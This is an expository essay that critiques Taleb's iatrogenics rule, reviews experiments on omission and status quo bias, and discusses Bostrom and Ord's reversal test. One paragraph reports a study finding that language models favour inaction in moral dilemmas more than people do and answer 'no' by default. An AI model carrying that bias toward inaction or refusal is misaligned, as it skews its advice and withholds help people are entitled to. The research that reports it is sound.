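# Critiques of iatrogenics reasoning: omission bias, status quo bias and the costs of inaction

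## What the iatrogenics rule says and what its critics object to

Iatrogenics is harm caused by an attempt to help. The word comes from the Greek *iatros*, healer, and in medicine it covers injuries from treatment, such as a drug's side effects or the complications of a needless operation. *Iatrogenics*, on the website Farnam Street, retells a stock example, the death of George Washington in 1799. Washington had a bacterial infection, and his doctors bled him, as was standard at the time. They took at least five pints and probably hastened his death.

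In *Antifragile* (2012), the trader and mathematician Nassim Nicholas Taleb extended the idea from medicine to policy. Taleb argues that anyone who tinkers with a complex system can do this kind of harm, and in a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, he groups central bankers, finance ministers and the invaders of Iraq with doctors who medicate children. His advice, called the iatrogenics rule here, is not to intervene unless the benefit is large relative to the harm, including harm that nobody has detected yet. Critics reply that the rule favours doing nothing, that people already lean that way, and that Taleb chose his medical examples selectively.

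Taleb defines iatrogenics more narrowly than doctors do, as "damage from treatment in excess of the benefits". His example is tonsillectomies, which harmed children who did not need the operation while its advocates publicized the gains to others. A drug that hurts a few patients and saves many causes iatrogenic injuries in the medical sense, but it is not iatrogenic in Taleb's sense because its benefits outweigh its harms.

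### Two principles

Chapter 21 of *Antifragile* rests the rule on two principles, which Taleb labels "Empiricism" and "Nonlinearity in Response".

Empiricism is a claim about the burden of proof, meaning who must supply evidence and loses without it. Taleb puts that burden on the intervener. In a passage that appears in Farnam Street's *Genetically Modified*, he accepts nature's way of doing things until someone refutes it, but considers the works of humans and science "flawed until proven otherwise". His first reason is that natural systems have survived an enormous number of shocks, including rare and extreme ones, a record no trial can match. His second is that harm can take a long time to show. People who doubted trans fats could not produce the evidence demanded of them because the damage took decades to become apparent. Taleb's rule would have required the makers to show that trans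 fats were safe.

The other principle is that the benefit of treating a condition rises steeply with its severity, while the harm stays roughly constant because it comes mostly from the treatment itself. Doctors who have watched a drug work on very sick patients will therefore overestimate what it does for patients who are only slightly ill. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist sympathetic to Taleb, gives a cardiac example in *Why Doctors (And Everybody Else) Should Read Books by Nassim Taleb*: opening a blocked artery with a stent during a major heart attack brings large and certain benefits, but doctors can't assume the same benefit from stenting a lesser narrowing in a patient with stable chest pain.

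### The break-even model

Taleb gave the severity principle a mathematical form in 2018, and Taleb and West (2022), in *Working With Convex Responses*, restated it for cancer medicine. They draw the benefit of a treatment as an S-shaped curve, nearly flat for mild conditions, then accelerating, then levelling off near a ceiling. They draw harm as a horizontal line. Write B(s) for the expected benefit at severity s, and H for the expected harm. The decision rule is then:

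treat if B(s) > H

The two lines cross at the break-even point, the severity at which expected benefit equals expected harm. A doctor should not treat a patient whose condition is milder than this, but the case for treatment strengthens quickly as severity rises above it.

Taleb's illustration is a blood pressure drug. The chance that a patient benefits is 5% if the pressure is mildly raised, 26% if it is high and 72% if it is severe. Put another way, doctors must treat twenty mild patients for one of them to benefit, but only about four in the high group. To reach a verdict the model also needs a figure for harm. Suppose that the drug carries a 10% chance of a harm exactly as weighty as the benefit, and then suppose instead that the chance is 2%. Subtracting harm from benefit gives the net result in percentage points:

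| Blood pressure | Chance of benefit | Net result if harm is 10% | Net result if harm is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5% | −5 | +3 |
| High | 26% | +16 | +24 |
| Severe | 72% | +62 | +70 |

The harm figure hardly matters for the severe patient, but the drug is worth taking for the mild patient only if that figure is below 5%. The shape of the curves doesn't show which side of 5% a real drug falls on, so researchers have to measure the harm, as they try to do in trials of blood pressure drugs and statins.

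Taleb answers that measurement misses some harms. Treating a mild case offers a small, likely gain but carries a small chance of a very large loss, and a trial may end before the loss appears. The blogger jacktlab, in *Antifragile: A Non-Bullshit Version*, illustrates this with rofecoxib (Vioxx), a joint painkiller. Trials had failed to detect its effects on the heart, and by jacktlab's count it led to at least 88,000 cases of serious heart disease before it left the market. On this argument, nobody could have calculated the drug's expected value correctly in advance, but anyone could have seen that the benefit of relieving mild joint pain was limited and that the possible harm was not similarly limited.

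That is a good reason to add something to H for unknown harm, but it doesn't determine how much. In the table's 2% column, the mild case turns negative only if hidden harm adds more than three further points. Three extra injuries per hundred patients would show up in a trial of a few thousand people unless they took years to develop. A one-in-a-thousand injury could escape notice, but it would have to be thirty times as bad as the benefit is good to have the same effect. Real drugs cause both delayed injuries and rare, severe ones, and how often they do so is again a matter for evidence.

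The weight given to each benefit and harm is also disputed. A post on The Health Care Blog about health trends for 2013 agrees with Taleb that people underestimate iatrogenic harm, but objects to outsiders deciding which benefits are too small to count. Relief from haemorrhoids may seem trivial to an expert but change a sufferer's life, and cancer specialists too readily dismiss a few more months of life. Two patients with the same blood pressure, the same drug and the same odds can have different break-even points because they value the outcomes differently.

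The model is also less strict than the rule. It favors treatment whenever expected benefit exceeds expected harm, which weighs gains and losses equally, and few people would object to that. The rule adds a margin, which Farnam Street sets at benefits "orders of magnitude higher" than those of leaving things alone. If the benefit had to be only three times the harm, a harm of 10% would require a benefit of 30%, and the patient with high blood pressure would go untreated and forgo a net gain of 16 points. At ten times the harm, the required benefit would be 100%, and even the severe patient would go untreated. A defender can say that the margin accounts for hidden harm, but then it is an estimate of that harm and can be too high.

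### Taleb on intervening too little

Taleb supports some interventions, though he expected readers to think he opposed them all. In a passage from chapter 7 of *Antifragile*, "Naive Intervention", he calls himself "equally worried about underintervention when it is truly necessary". The law professor Josh Blackman (2013) reprints the passage in *taleb on burkeanism and non naive interventionism*. Taleb argues that people do too much where the benefits are minimal and the risks large, and too little in emergencies. He wants firm action to protect the environment and limit the size of companies, and he accepts that speed limits on highways save lives because the danger rises disproportionately with speed. He also likes the case of Drachten, a Dutch town that became safer after removing its street signs, but he warns against concluding that all rules should go.

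Taleb is bolder in medicine than most doctors. He would encourage every speculative treatment when a patient is close to death, and would leave only the nearly healthy untreated. In remarks that appear in *Nassim Taleb Takes a Shot at Libertarianism*, he opposes drugs for mild illness, favours using them "very aggressively" for severe conditions, and says that governments should likewise intervene only when necessary, mostly to prevent whole systems from failing.

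Taleb believes that people usually err by doing too much. In the passage on Farnam Street, he argues that an illusion of control makes them default to action even where inaction would serve them better. Gamblers throw the dice hard when they need a high number, which is harmless, but the same impulse is dangerous in a doctor or an army. Taleb calls the tendency intervention bias (psychologists usually say action bias), and he thinks it leads to a "denigration of acts of omission." People get no credit, for example, for an operation they did not perform. Incentives also favor action, since a manager who does nothing about a competitor's new product looks idle, whether or not that was the right decision.

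The charge that the rule simply favours inaction is too crude, but it has more force outside emergencies, where most decisions in medicine and policy are made. Many more people have slightly raised blood pressure than are close to death, and a government usually has to decide about a threat before it becomes acute.

### Harmful action and harmful inaction

Someone deciding whether to intervene can err by acting and doing harm, or by holding back and letting harm happen. The cost of inaction is the harm that occurs, or the benefit lost, because nobody acted. In the break-even model, it is the benefit B(s) that an untreated patient goes without.

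Putting the burden of proof on one side reduces one of these errors but increases the other. Suppose regulators must judge 100 new treatments with imperfect evidence, and 60 of the treatments would do more good than harm. With a lenient standard, they approve 55 of the good treatments and 20 of the bad ones. With a strict standard, they approve 35 good and 5 bad. The strict standard keeps 15 more harmful treatments from patients, but also 20 more helpful ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad treatment does compared with the benefit of a helpful one, which cannot be determined from a general presumption against acting.

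Jha imagines a billionaire paying a hiker in rattlesnake country $10 for each rock lifted. Wrongly leaving a rock alone costs $10, but wrongly lifting one can be fatal, so the hiker should demand strong evidence before lifting any. Jha also describes a patient who is bleeding to death. In that case hesitation is the more dangerous mistake, and a doctor should act at once even if the action is not the best available. Jha concludes that the burden of proof should vary with the stakes on each side. It should be high for a screening test that healthy people will take and much lower for treating a dangerous blockage in the heart's main artery. This keeps what is sound in the severity principle but drops the idea that the person intervening always carries the same burden.

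The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015), who is generally sympathetic to Taleb, has a similar doubt. Arguments from the burden of proof remind him of a one-sided bet, in which someone counts what could go wrong with one option and forgets to do the same for the other. He makes an exception for risks that would affect everyone at once. For such cases Taleb (2014) and his co-authors have a separate argument, the precautionary principle, which is based on the risk of ruin, a loss too large to recover from.

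A dispute over homeopathy shows how the harm from inaction can be overlooked. Taleb defended homeopathic remedies on Twitter as harmless placebos that might keep people from over-treating marginal symptoms. That is a fair application of his rule for someone with a passing ache. The writer Cory Doctorow, whose reply appears in Freethought Blogs' *Is homeopathy harmless?* (2015), pointed to people with cancer and other serious diseases who take the placebo in place of effective treatment and are harmed because their disease goes untreated.

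### Three criticisms

Critics of the rule often run three complaints together, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

One objection is psychological. Omission bias is the preference for harmful inaction over less harmful action, and status quo bias is an unjustified preference for an option because it is the current state of affairs. If people already have these biases, a rule that favours inaction will make their decisions worse. A commenter on Gelman's post recalls that Jonathan Baron, a psychologist who studies such judgments, called the precautionary principle an example of omission bias because it ignores potential benefits. This objection contradicts Taleb, who holds that people err towards action. Experiments can test which tendency is stronger, and in what circumstances.

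Critics also question, on philosophical grounds, why the existing state of affairs deserves the benefit of the doubt, an objection that would stand even if people had no bias. Taleb appeals to nature's record of survival. The transhumanist writer G. Stolyarov replies, in *Fragile Reasoning in Nassim Taleb's "Antifragile"*, that evolution killed most organisms early and drove about 99.9% of species to extinction. Survival is also a low standard. Stolyarov observes that a traditional fasting calendar may do its followers no great harm and still be far from the best schedule. Taleb's preference for removing things over adding them raises a problem within his own position. As jacktlab points out, removal also changes a system that nobody fully understands, and the discarded part may have had a hidden use. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review: Antifragile* that "At some point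 you have to do a thing", though he accepts the warning about overconfident theories.

The last complaint is about selective evidence. Stolyarov calls Taleb's discussion of iatrogenics mostly anecdotal and dependent on old medicine, citing Washington's death and a 1930 study of children, and says it omits the defeat of smallpox and polio and the fall in cancer death rates. He grants that there may be some merit in leaving minor conditions alone and treating grave ones aggressively. But he worries that a patient cannot always tell which is which, since a small skin lesion that troubles nobody may be the start of a deadly cancer that the body cannot heal by itself. The break-even model assumes the severity of the condition is known, but the patient with the lesion can learn it only by seeing a doctor, which the rule, read loosely, advises against. The old cases show that doctors can do harm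 for generations without noticing, but they are no basis for estimating H for a particular drug today.

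## Experiments on whether people prefer inaction and the status quo

### The vaccine experiments

Psychologists have studied omission bias mostly through hypothetical choices about vaccines. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ritov and Baron asked people to suppose that a flu epidemic would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children. Subjects named the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their own child. A parent who wants only to keep the child alive should accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. According to *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994), most subjects answered well below 9. Those subjects accepted about 5 on average, and some accepted no risk at all.

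Suppose the vaccine kills 7 in 10,000 children. A parent who accepts a risk of at most 5 in 10,000 refuses it, so the child's risk of death stays at 10 in 10,000 instead of falling to 7. If every parent did the same, 3 more children in every 10,000 would die. People who tolerate no risk would refuse even a vaccine that kills 1 in 10,000, which would mean 9 extra deaths per 10,000. In the break-even model's terms, the average reluctant subject wanted the benefit to be twice the harm.

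People were much less reluctant to vaccinate when Ritov and Baron told them that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the flu anyway. They were also more willing to vaccinate when the vaccine caused no deaths but sometimes failed to prevent the flu, even though the number of deaths was the same.

In 1994 Baron and Ritov gave a similar scenario to 41 people and asked how likely they were to vaccinate. About 20% said they would probably refuse a vaccine that killed 1 in 10,000 people. This rose to 34% at 5 deaths per 10,000, half the risk of the flu, and to 51% at 9. At 13 deaths, when the vaccine was more dangerous than the flu, 12% still said they would probably vaccinate.

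In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (1994), Asch, Baron and colleagues surveyed parents about the whooping cough vaccine. They wrote to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against it, and 103 replied. Of these, 43 had not vaccinated their children or did not intend to. These 43 parents were more likely than the others to think the vaccine was riskier than going without it. They also showed more omission bias on test questions than vaccinating parents who held the same beliefs about the danger.

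That result makes it harder to dismiss the bias as a product of odd questionnaires, but it is only a correlation. Parents who had already refused the vaccine may have adopted the reasoning to defend their decision, and readers of such a magazine were not typical. *When taking action means accepting responsibility*, another survey of parents, similarly found that those with a stronger omission bias gave vaccination a lower priority, and linked this to the blame those parents expected to bear for side effects.

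### The pull of the status quo

The economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave questionnaires to 486 students. One question concerned an inheritance from a great-uncle. In the neutral version the student inherited cash and chose among four investments. In the other versions much of the money was already in one of the four, and the student could leave it there or move it at no significant cost. Each student saw only one version. These are the shares who chose each investment:

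| Investment | Money already there | Neutral version | Money already in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk shares | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk shares | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury securities | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

In Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiment, students chose each investment most often when they had inherited it from a great-uncle. The groups were small, with between 18 and 45 students inheriting each investment, and only the result for municipal bonds is statistically significant on its own. The case for status quo bias comes from the whole set of questions, which also covered budgets, jobs and car colours. The status quo had a significant advantage in 31 of 54 comparisons, while chance alone would produce about five at the significance level used.

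They also estimated how much the label was worth. If N is the share of people who choose an option under neutral wording, then roughly:

share when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83N

share when something else is the status quo = 0.83N

If half the students would choose an option from a neutral list of two, about 59% would therefore choose it as the status quo and 41% as the alternative. This gap of about 17 points can decide only close choices. The iatrogenics rule also matters most in close choices, such as whether to treat a mild condition, so a bias towards leaving things alone would do the most damage there.

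The students had no money at stake, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied real decisions. Harvard employees could choose among several health plans, but only about 3% switched in a year. To find out whether the others stayed because they were satisfied or just out of inertia, Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared people who had enrolled before 1980 with people of the same age who had enrolled in 1985 or 1986 and so had no existing plan to keep. Among those aged 21 to 31, 27% of the earlier enrollees had the traditional Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, against 6% of the later ones. At ages 52 to 61, the figures were 50% and 25%. Switching would have had to be more than ten times as common for the earlier enrollees' choices to match those of the later ones.

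Some of that gap may reflect sensible choices. The traditional plan let patients choose their own doctors, and someone who has seen the same doctor for ten years has a reason to stay that a new employee lacks. When a cheaper version of the plan with the same freedom of choice appeared in 1985, it drew 466 of the traditional plan's members, about 5% of all enrollees. Employees evidently could switch plans when the change was small.

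The retirement data are weaker evidence. University staff in the TIAA-CREF pension scheme could change how their future contributions were split between a bond-based fund and a share fund every year at no cost. Only 28% had ever done so. But new members of the same age chose much the same splits as old members, so there is little sign that the old members were keeping splits they would no longer choose. Few people seem to have thought hard about the matter, since only one in three called the original split an informed choice.

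### Separating inaction from the status quo

In the inheritance question, as in the health plan data, keeping the status quo also means doing nothing, so a preference for either would produce the same result. Ritov and Baron separated the two in 1992 with scenarios in which things would change unless the subject acted. People tended to let the change happen. They showed no preference for the status quo when both options required action, but they still preferred inaction when both options led to something new. Ritov and Baron concluded that what looked like status quo bias was largely omission bias.

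The difference between preferring inaction and preferring the status quo matters in medicine because doing nothing often fails to keep things as they are. An untreated infection may spread, and a tumour may grow. People who mainly want to preserve the status quo would be keen to treat a worsening condition, while people who mainly dislike acting may let it get worse.

In 1994 Maurice Schweitzer, like Ritov and Baron, found omission bias where neither option was the status quo, but he also found status quo bias where neither option was an omission. Baron and Ritov then got mixed results. In one experiment, 63 people rated decisions about pension funds and trade policy on a scale from −100 to 100. They rated an option about 7 or 8 points higher if it kept the interest rate or the unemployment rate where it was, whether or not that required action.

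Another experiment, with 89 people, concerned drugs for high cholesterol. When a prescription would continue automatically unless the patient asked for a change, 44% of the subjects favoured doing nothing overall and 22% favoured acting, though the effects on cholesterol were the same. When the patient had to choose actively between the old drug and a new one, the old drug had no reliable advantage. Both biases seem to exist, but the preference for inaction appears in more of these experiments. Even so, roughly half the subjects in the pension and trade experiment rated the act and the omission exactly alike.

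### Why people might lean towards inaction

Some reluctance to change is rational, because switching may cost money and comparing eight health plans takes time. These reasons explain little of the reluctance found in the questionnaires, which either ruled out switching costs or gave no reason to expect any, so psychologists have looked for other explanations.

Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. If people take inaction as their starting point, the deaths a vaccine causes are losses and the deaths it prevents are gains, so a vaccine with equal numbers of each looks bad. This could lead people to accept at most 5 deaths from a vaccine that prevents 10. It cannot easily explain why they would accept none, because even a person who weighs losses very heavily should accept some risk for a large gain.

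Regret may also explain why people prefer inaction. In a scenario by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, two investors each miss out on $1,200, one by switching shares and the other by deciding not to switch. A large majority of respondents thought the one who switched would feel more regret. Kahneman and Dale Miller explained such results with norm theory, which holds that people judge an outcome against the alternative that comes most easily to mind. They argued that people usually find it easier to imagine not doing something they did than doing something they didn't do. On this account, people compare an act that turns out badly with having done nothing, which makes it seem worse than an equally bad omission.

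Baron and Ritov think a simple "do no harm" heuristic would account for most of their results. People who follow it avoid acts that cause harm, even when the benefits make up for it. This heuristic is close to a careless reading of Taleb's rule. Taleb does weigh benefits, so the resemblance does not refute his rule, but it suggests that many people will find the careless reading natural.

### Objections and replications

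Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, argued that earlier researchers had shown neither that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate nor that such reluctance would be a mistake. In their own experiment with 103 students and 192 other adults, a clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate when the vaccine and the disease were equally risky. They attributed the apparent majority against vaccination in earlier studies to faulty measurement. Participants' choices followed the regret they expected to feel, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse. Few mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choices.

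Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, collected new data with methods meant to address the criticisms and found omission bias again. But they now thought that the bias depended largely on whether a person causes harm directly or indirectly, and less on action itself. They also acknowledged that some subjects had the opposite bias and preferred to act. They argued that omission bias is worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority has it.

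That is a fair defence where a minority can do a lot of harm, as with vaccination against a contagious disease. It is less useful to a critic of Taleb who argues that people in general already lean too far towards inaction. The vaccine evidence suggests that many people weigh the risks about evenly, a sizeable group leans towards inaction, and a smaller group leans towards action.

The evidence for status quo bias has held up better. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions with two online samples of just over 300 Americans each, and registered their plans in advance. They found strong support for the bias in the questions about a budget, an inheritance and a choice of college jobs, but did not find it in the question about the colour of a car. Like the original questions, these involved imaginary choices,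 so the replication confirms that wording affects people's answers but does not show how much inertia harms them in real life.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022), a meta-analysis of omission bias, pooled 49 results from 13 articles. On average, people judged harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate difference (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). Some of the paper's tests suggested that researchers had published positive results more readily than negative ones, in which case the true figure is lower. The effect was also stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. The objection to Taleb is about decisions, so the average probably overstates the support for it.

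Language models also tend to favour inaction in moral dilemmas. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with people. In the first study, the models and 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. The models endorsed inaction more often than the people did when a rule conflicted with a better overall result. A second study, with 490 people, confirmed this and also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rewording the question could change the advice even when the act was the same. These models were of GPT-4o's generation, and newer ones may behave differently.

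### When people prefer to act

Taleb holds that people intervene too much, and norm theory implies that he could be right in some settings. If people judge outcomes against what is normal, they should regret inaction more where action is normal. Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007), in *Action Bias among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers*, looked for this effect in penalty kicks, where diving is normal. Goalkeepers have to choose a direction before they can see clearly where the ball is going. In 286 kicks from top leagues and championships, they stayed in the centre only 6.3% of the time. They saved 14% of kicks when they dived left, 13% when they dived right and 33% when they stayed put.

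The 33% save rate comes from six saves in 18 attempts. Luck or good anticipation also raised it, because 10 of those 18 kicks went to the centre, compared with 29% of all kicks. Goalkeepers who stayed in the centre saved 60% of the central kicks they faced and none of the others. At that rate, a goalkeeper who always stayed there would have saved about 17% of the 286 kicks. The same calculation gives about 12% for always diving left and 11% for always diving right. Staying in the centre still has the highest save rate, but by a much smaller margin than in the raw figures, and the 60% is based on only ten kicks.

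Bar-Eli and colleagues also surveyed 32 leading Israeli goalkeepers to test their explanation. Twenty-five regarded diving as more normal than staying in the centre. Fifteen said they would feel as bad as possible about conceding a goal whether they had dived or stayed in the centre. Of the 15 who did distinguish, 11 said they would feel worse after staying, a result just short of statistical significance.

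A more basic problem, which Bar-Eli and colleagues acknowledge, is that if goalkeepers stayed in the centre more often, kickers would aim for the corners more often and the advantage would disappear. *Should I stay or should I go?* (2009), a reply, treats the penalty as a game between two players who each anticipate the other. Using 1,043 kicks from the German Bundesliga as well as the earlier data, it concludes that goalkeepers come very close to the best strategy. On that analysis, diving is a good rule of thumb rather than a bias, which makes this famous example of action bias a shaky one.

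Better support for Taleb comes from experiments that Bar-Eli and colleagues cite in passing. In a different 1994 paper, Ritov and Baron found that when people expected someone to act, they judged a bad result of inaction more harshly than the same result of action. Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues (2002) asked about a football coach whose team had just lost heavily. People thought it more normal for the coach to change the line-up than to keep it, but thought the reverse after a win. Bar-Eli and colleagues suggest that governments and central banks feel the same pressure to act when the economy is doing badly.

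If that is right, Taleb and his critics are each describing part of human behaviour. A healthy child due for a vaccine has no complaint, so a parent can easily regard doing nothing as the default. When a patient comes to a doctor in pain, or a minister faces reporters after a disaster, others expect action. A rule against intervening would reinforce the tendency toward inaction in the first kind of case and correct the tendency toward action in the second. Nobody has measured which kind is more common in medicine or politics, so neither side can claim that people in general err in the direction it describes.

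### Known risks and hidden ones

Ritov and Baron told their subjects how many children the flu would kill, then had them set a limit on the vaccine's death rate as if that rate would also be known exactly. But Taleb's rule is for cases where nobody knows how much harm an intervention does. A parent who didn't quite believe the official figure, and set a limit of 5 instead of 10, could be allowing for unrecorded deaths, which is the kind of caution Taleb recommends.

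Variations on the experiment are compatible with the more charitable reading, that subjects were allowing for hidden deaths from the vaccine. They were less reluctant to vaccinate when the vaccine killed only children who would have died anyway, and when it killed nobody but sometimes failed. In both versions, subjects knew that the vaccine could not kill a child who would otherwise have survived, so they had no hidden deaths to allow for. But a preference for indirect harm over direct harm would explain the second result equally well, and these designs cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

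One version of the 1990 experiment comes closer to testing hidden harm. Ritov and Baron told subjects that the danger from the vaccine was concentrated in a certain group of children, but that no test could identify them. The overall risk was the same as before, so subjects had no reason to change their minds, yet they became more reluctant to vaccinate. Their reluctance did not change when they were told instead that the danger from the flu was concentrated in such a group.

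Taleb would defend treating a disease and a vaccine differently when the disease is old and has a long record and the vaccine is new and does not. The subjects had no such reason, since they knew the overall risk of each. Their reaction is evidence that people can mistake an irrelevant gap in knowledge for a hidden danger, and anyone who applies the rule by instinct risks making the same mistake.

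The reluctant subjects wanted twice as much benefit as harm, while Farnam Street's version of the rule requires "orders of magnitude" more. With the same figures, even if that meant only ten times, the lowest figure that fits the phrase, a parent following the rule could accept a vaccine that killed 1 child in 10,000 but not one that killed 2. Refusing the second vaccine would save lives only if its testers had missed more than 8 deaths per 10,000, over four times the number they had found.

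## The reversal test and the case for leaving things alone

Someone who prefers the status quo may still be right, if it happens to be the best option available. Experiments on choice cannot settle whether it is. In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to check. They wrote about opposition to raising human intelligence by genetic engineering, but the method applies to any quantity that can go up or down.

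### The test and its rationale

When someone thinks that increasing a quantity would have bad consequences overall, the reversal test is to ask whether decreasing it would be bad too. Someone who says yes believes the present value is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction makes things worse. Bostrom and Ord hold that this person should then give a reason for the belief. Without one, status quo bias is a likely explanation.

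V(x) is how good things are when the quantity has the value x. At a local optimum, which is a peak in the curve of V, V(x + d) and V(x − d) are both lower than V(x) for any small change d. Wherever the curve slopes, a small step uphill is an improvement. Most curves have few peaks, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were at one of them.

The reversal test is weaker for large changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. Someone who sleeps six hours a night might gain from a seventh hour and still be worse off with twelve. A person who rejects both twelve hours and none need only believe that the best amount lies somewhere in between.

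Bostrom and Ord apply the reversal test to the length of a healthy life. In the Alignment Forum's version, someone opposes longer lives because of overpopulation. Shorter lives would relieve overpopulation, but few people who make this objection want them. The US President's Council on Bioethics came close to applying the test in its report *Beyond Therapy*. After setting out its worries about longer lives, the council wondered whether people already live too long. It wrote that it would not favour reducing the average lifespan, although it did not consider the present average ideal. Bostrom and Ord think the council dropped the subject too soon. If a longer and a shorter maximum lifespan would both be worse than the present one, the council needed to explain why.

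A preference for the current average height passes the reversal test. If everyone became four inches taller, existing clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit, and nobody would obviously gain. The same would be true if everyone became shorter. This defence works even if the present height isn't ideal, because people have already built things to suit it. Bostrom and Ord add that the example is artificial. In real populations, people grow taller partly because they eat better, which is no reason to stop them from growing.

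### The poisoned water supply

An opponent of enhancement can reply that any change in intelligence would be disruptive. Bostrom and Ord designed the double reversal test to answer such replies.

1. A chemical gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage, lowering the average to 95. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other water. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently adds 5 points. It seems clear that people should take it and keep the average at 100.
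2. Years later the chemical is about to disappear. The therapy is permanent, so the average will rise to 105 unless someone intervenes.
3. People could stay at 100 by poisoning the water again or having minor brain surgery. Bostrom and Ord think this would be absurd.
4. A population at 105 is as intelligent as one that took the therapy without ever being poisoned. Anyone who accepts the rise to 105 in the story therefore has a strong reason to accept the therapy in ordinary circumstances.

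The story, like Ritov and Baron's 1992 experiments, separates two meanings of the status quo: the present value of a quantity, and whatever happens if nobody acts. People must act at first to keep intelligence where it is, and later to stop it rising.

This leaves room for omission bias. A person who dislikes harmful acts would refuse to poison the water even if a lower average were better for society, so the refusal is weak evidence about which outcome that person prefers. Bostrom and Ord accept that acting and allowing may differ morally, and they limit their claim to consequences, but readers of the story may not judge the consequences separately from the act. It would be fairer to ask whether people would be glad or sorry to hear that the chemical was disappearing.

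### Evolution and Taleb's appeal to nature

Bostrom and Ord discuss four kinds of reason that could justify the present value. One comes from evolution. If a larger or smaller heart had suited the human body better, natural selection would probably have produced it, so anyone who thinks the average heart is the wrong size has to explain why. Bostrom and Ord think this argument succeeds when four conditions hold:

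- The trait has the same role now as it had in the Pleistocene, when humans were evolving. A taste for sugar was useful when calories were scarce, but it now contributes to obesity and diabetes.
- The trade-offs are unchanged. Larger brains once carried a heavy cost in food and made birth more dangerous, but many people now have plenty of food and access to caesarean sections.
- Evolution had enough time to find the best value. Some traits need several mutations at once, which may never have occurred together.
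- The trait affects well-being as it affected reproduction. Cruelty may have helped some people to leave more descendants, but it is disastrous for human welfare.

They think the ratio of heart size to body size may well meet all four conditions, but that intelligence does not.

Taleb's deference to nature, and to whatever has lasted, is a form of this argument. Taleb, Read and colleagues concede in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) that nature "may not have arrived at the best solution" to a problem people care about. This concession makes their claim easier to defend but too weak to pass the reversal test, because long survival is evidence that the present arrangement will not destroy the system, not that a small change would make things worse.

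In medicine, the condition about well-being often fails. Natural selection gives people little protection against diseases that strike after they have raised their children. If blood pressure tends to rise with age, that is not evidence that a sixty-year-old is better off with the higher pressure.

In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Janhonen extends the evolutionary argument to status quo bias and suggests that this innate tendency probably has some lasting adaptive value. That may be so, but the same conditions apply, since a wariness of change that once kept people alive may not help them choose a health plan.

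Taleb sometimes passes the reversal test because he isn't defending the status quo. For example, he would be happy for doctors to give fewer drugs to people who are only slightly ill. Bostrom and Ord concede that the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass for a similar reason, since he opposes genetic enhancement but seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children's traits. To use the test against Taleb, a critic would have to find a quantity that he wants to keep at its current level.

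### Transition costs, risk and who counts

The cost of making a change can justify keeping the status quo even when a better alternative exists. Bostrom and Ord's example is the United States, which might be better off with metric units but would pay heavily to adopt them. They point out that such costs come once, while the benefits may be permanent. For example, a switch that cost $50 billion and saved $2 billion a year would pay for itself in 25 years. If children became more intelligent, schools might need new curricula, but they already rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons.

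Christian Weidemann, in a 2009 essay on the burden of proof in applied ethics, objected that the double reversal test can obscure transition costs, which may matter most in practice. The water story does hide some of them. By the time intelligence rises to 105, the population has already developed the therapy and treated everyone, so the extra 5 points appear to be free. Ordinarily, people would have to pay for the therapy to get those points. The test therefore includes the cost of adapting to higher intelligence, but not the cost of producing it.

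Risk is another possible reason to leave things alone. The current value may not be the best, but the possible losses from changing it may be much larger than the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord answer that a change can also turn out better than anyone expected. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or most of the other benefits. For Bostrom and Ord, uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains.

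Taleb's best cases, such as taking Vioxx for mild joint pain, can meet that condition. Raising intelligence is different because nobody knows how large the gains might be. Bostrom and Ord also note that it could reduce other risks, for example by helping people deal with pandemics. A defender of the status quo therefore has to estimate the gains and losses in each case and can't rely on uncertainty alone.

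The remaining reason Bostrom and Ord consider for leaving intelligence as it is comes from person-affecting ethics, which holds that we should benefit people who already exist or who will exist whatever we decide. On this view, there may be no moral reason to have a more intelligent child instead of a different, less intelligent one. Bostrom and Ord reply that almost everyone would object to deliberately selecting embryos with disorders that cause severe cognitive impairment. Anyone who accepts that objection needs to explain why similar reasons would not favour selecting for higher intelligence. The theory also gives little reason to oppose making existing people more intelligent. Hardly anyone would eat lead paint to become less intelligent, and nobody thinks it is bad for children that their minds develop.

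### What survives the objections

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that favouring the status quo can be fully rational. Nebel relies on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that people have reason to preserve existing valuable things, even if they could replace them with things of equal or greater value. In the Bible, Job loses his children and God later gives him ten more, but Job still has reason to regret losing the first ones, however good the new ones are. People likewise have some reason to keep the *Mona Lisa* or the University of Oxford even if they could have a slightly better painting or university instead.

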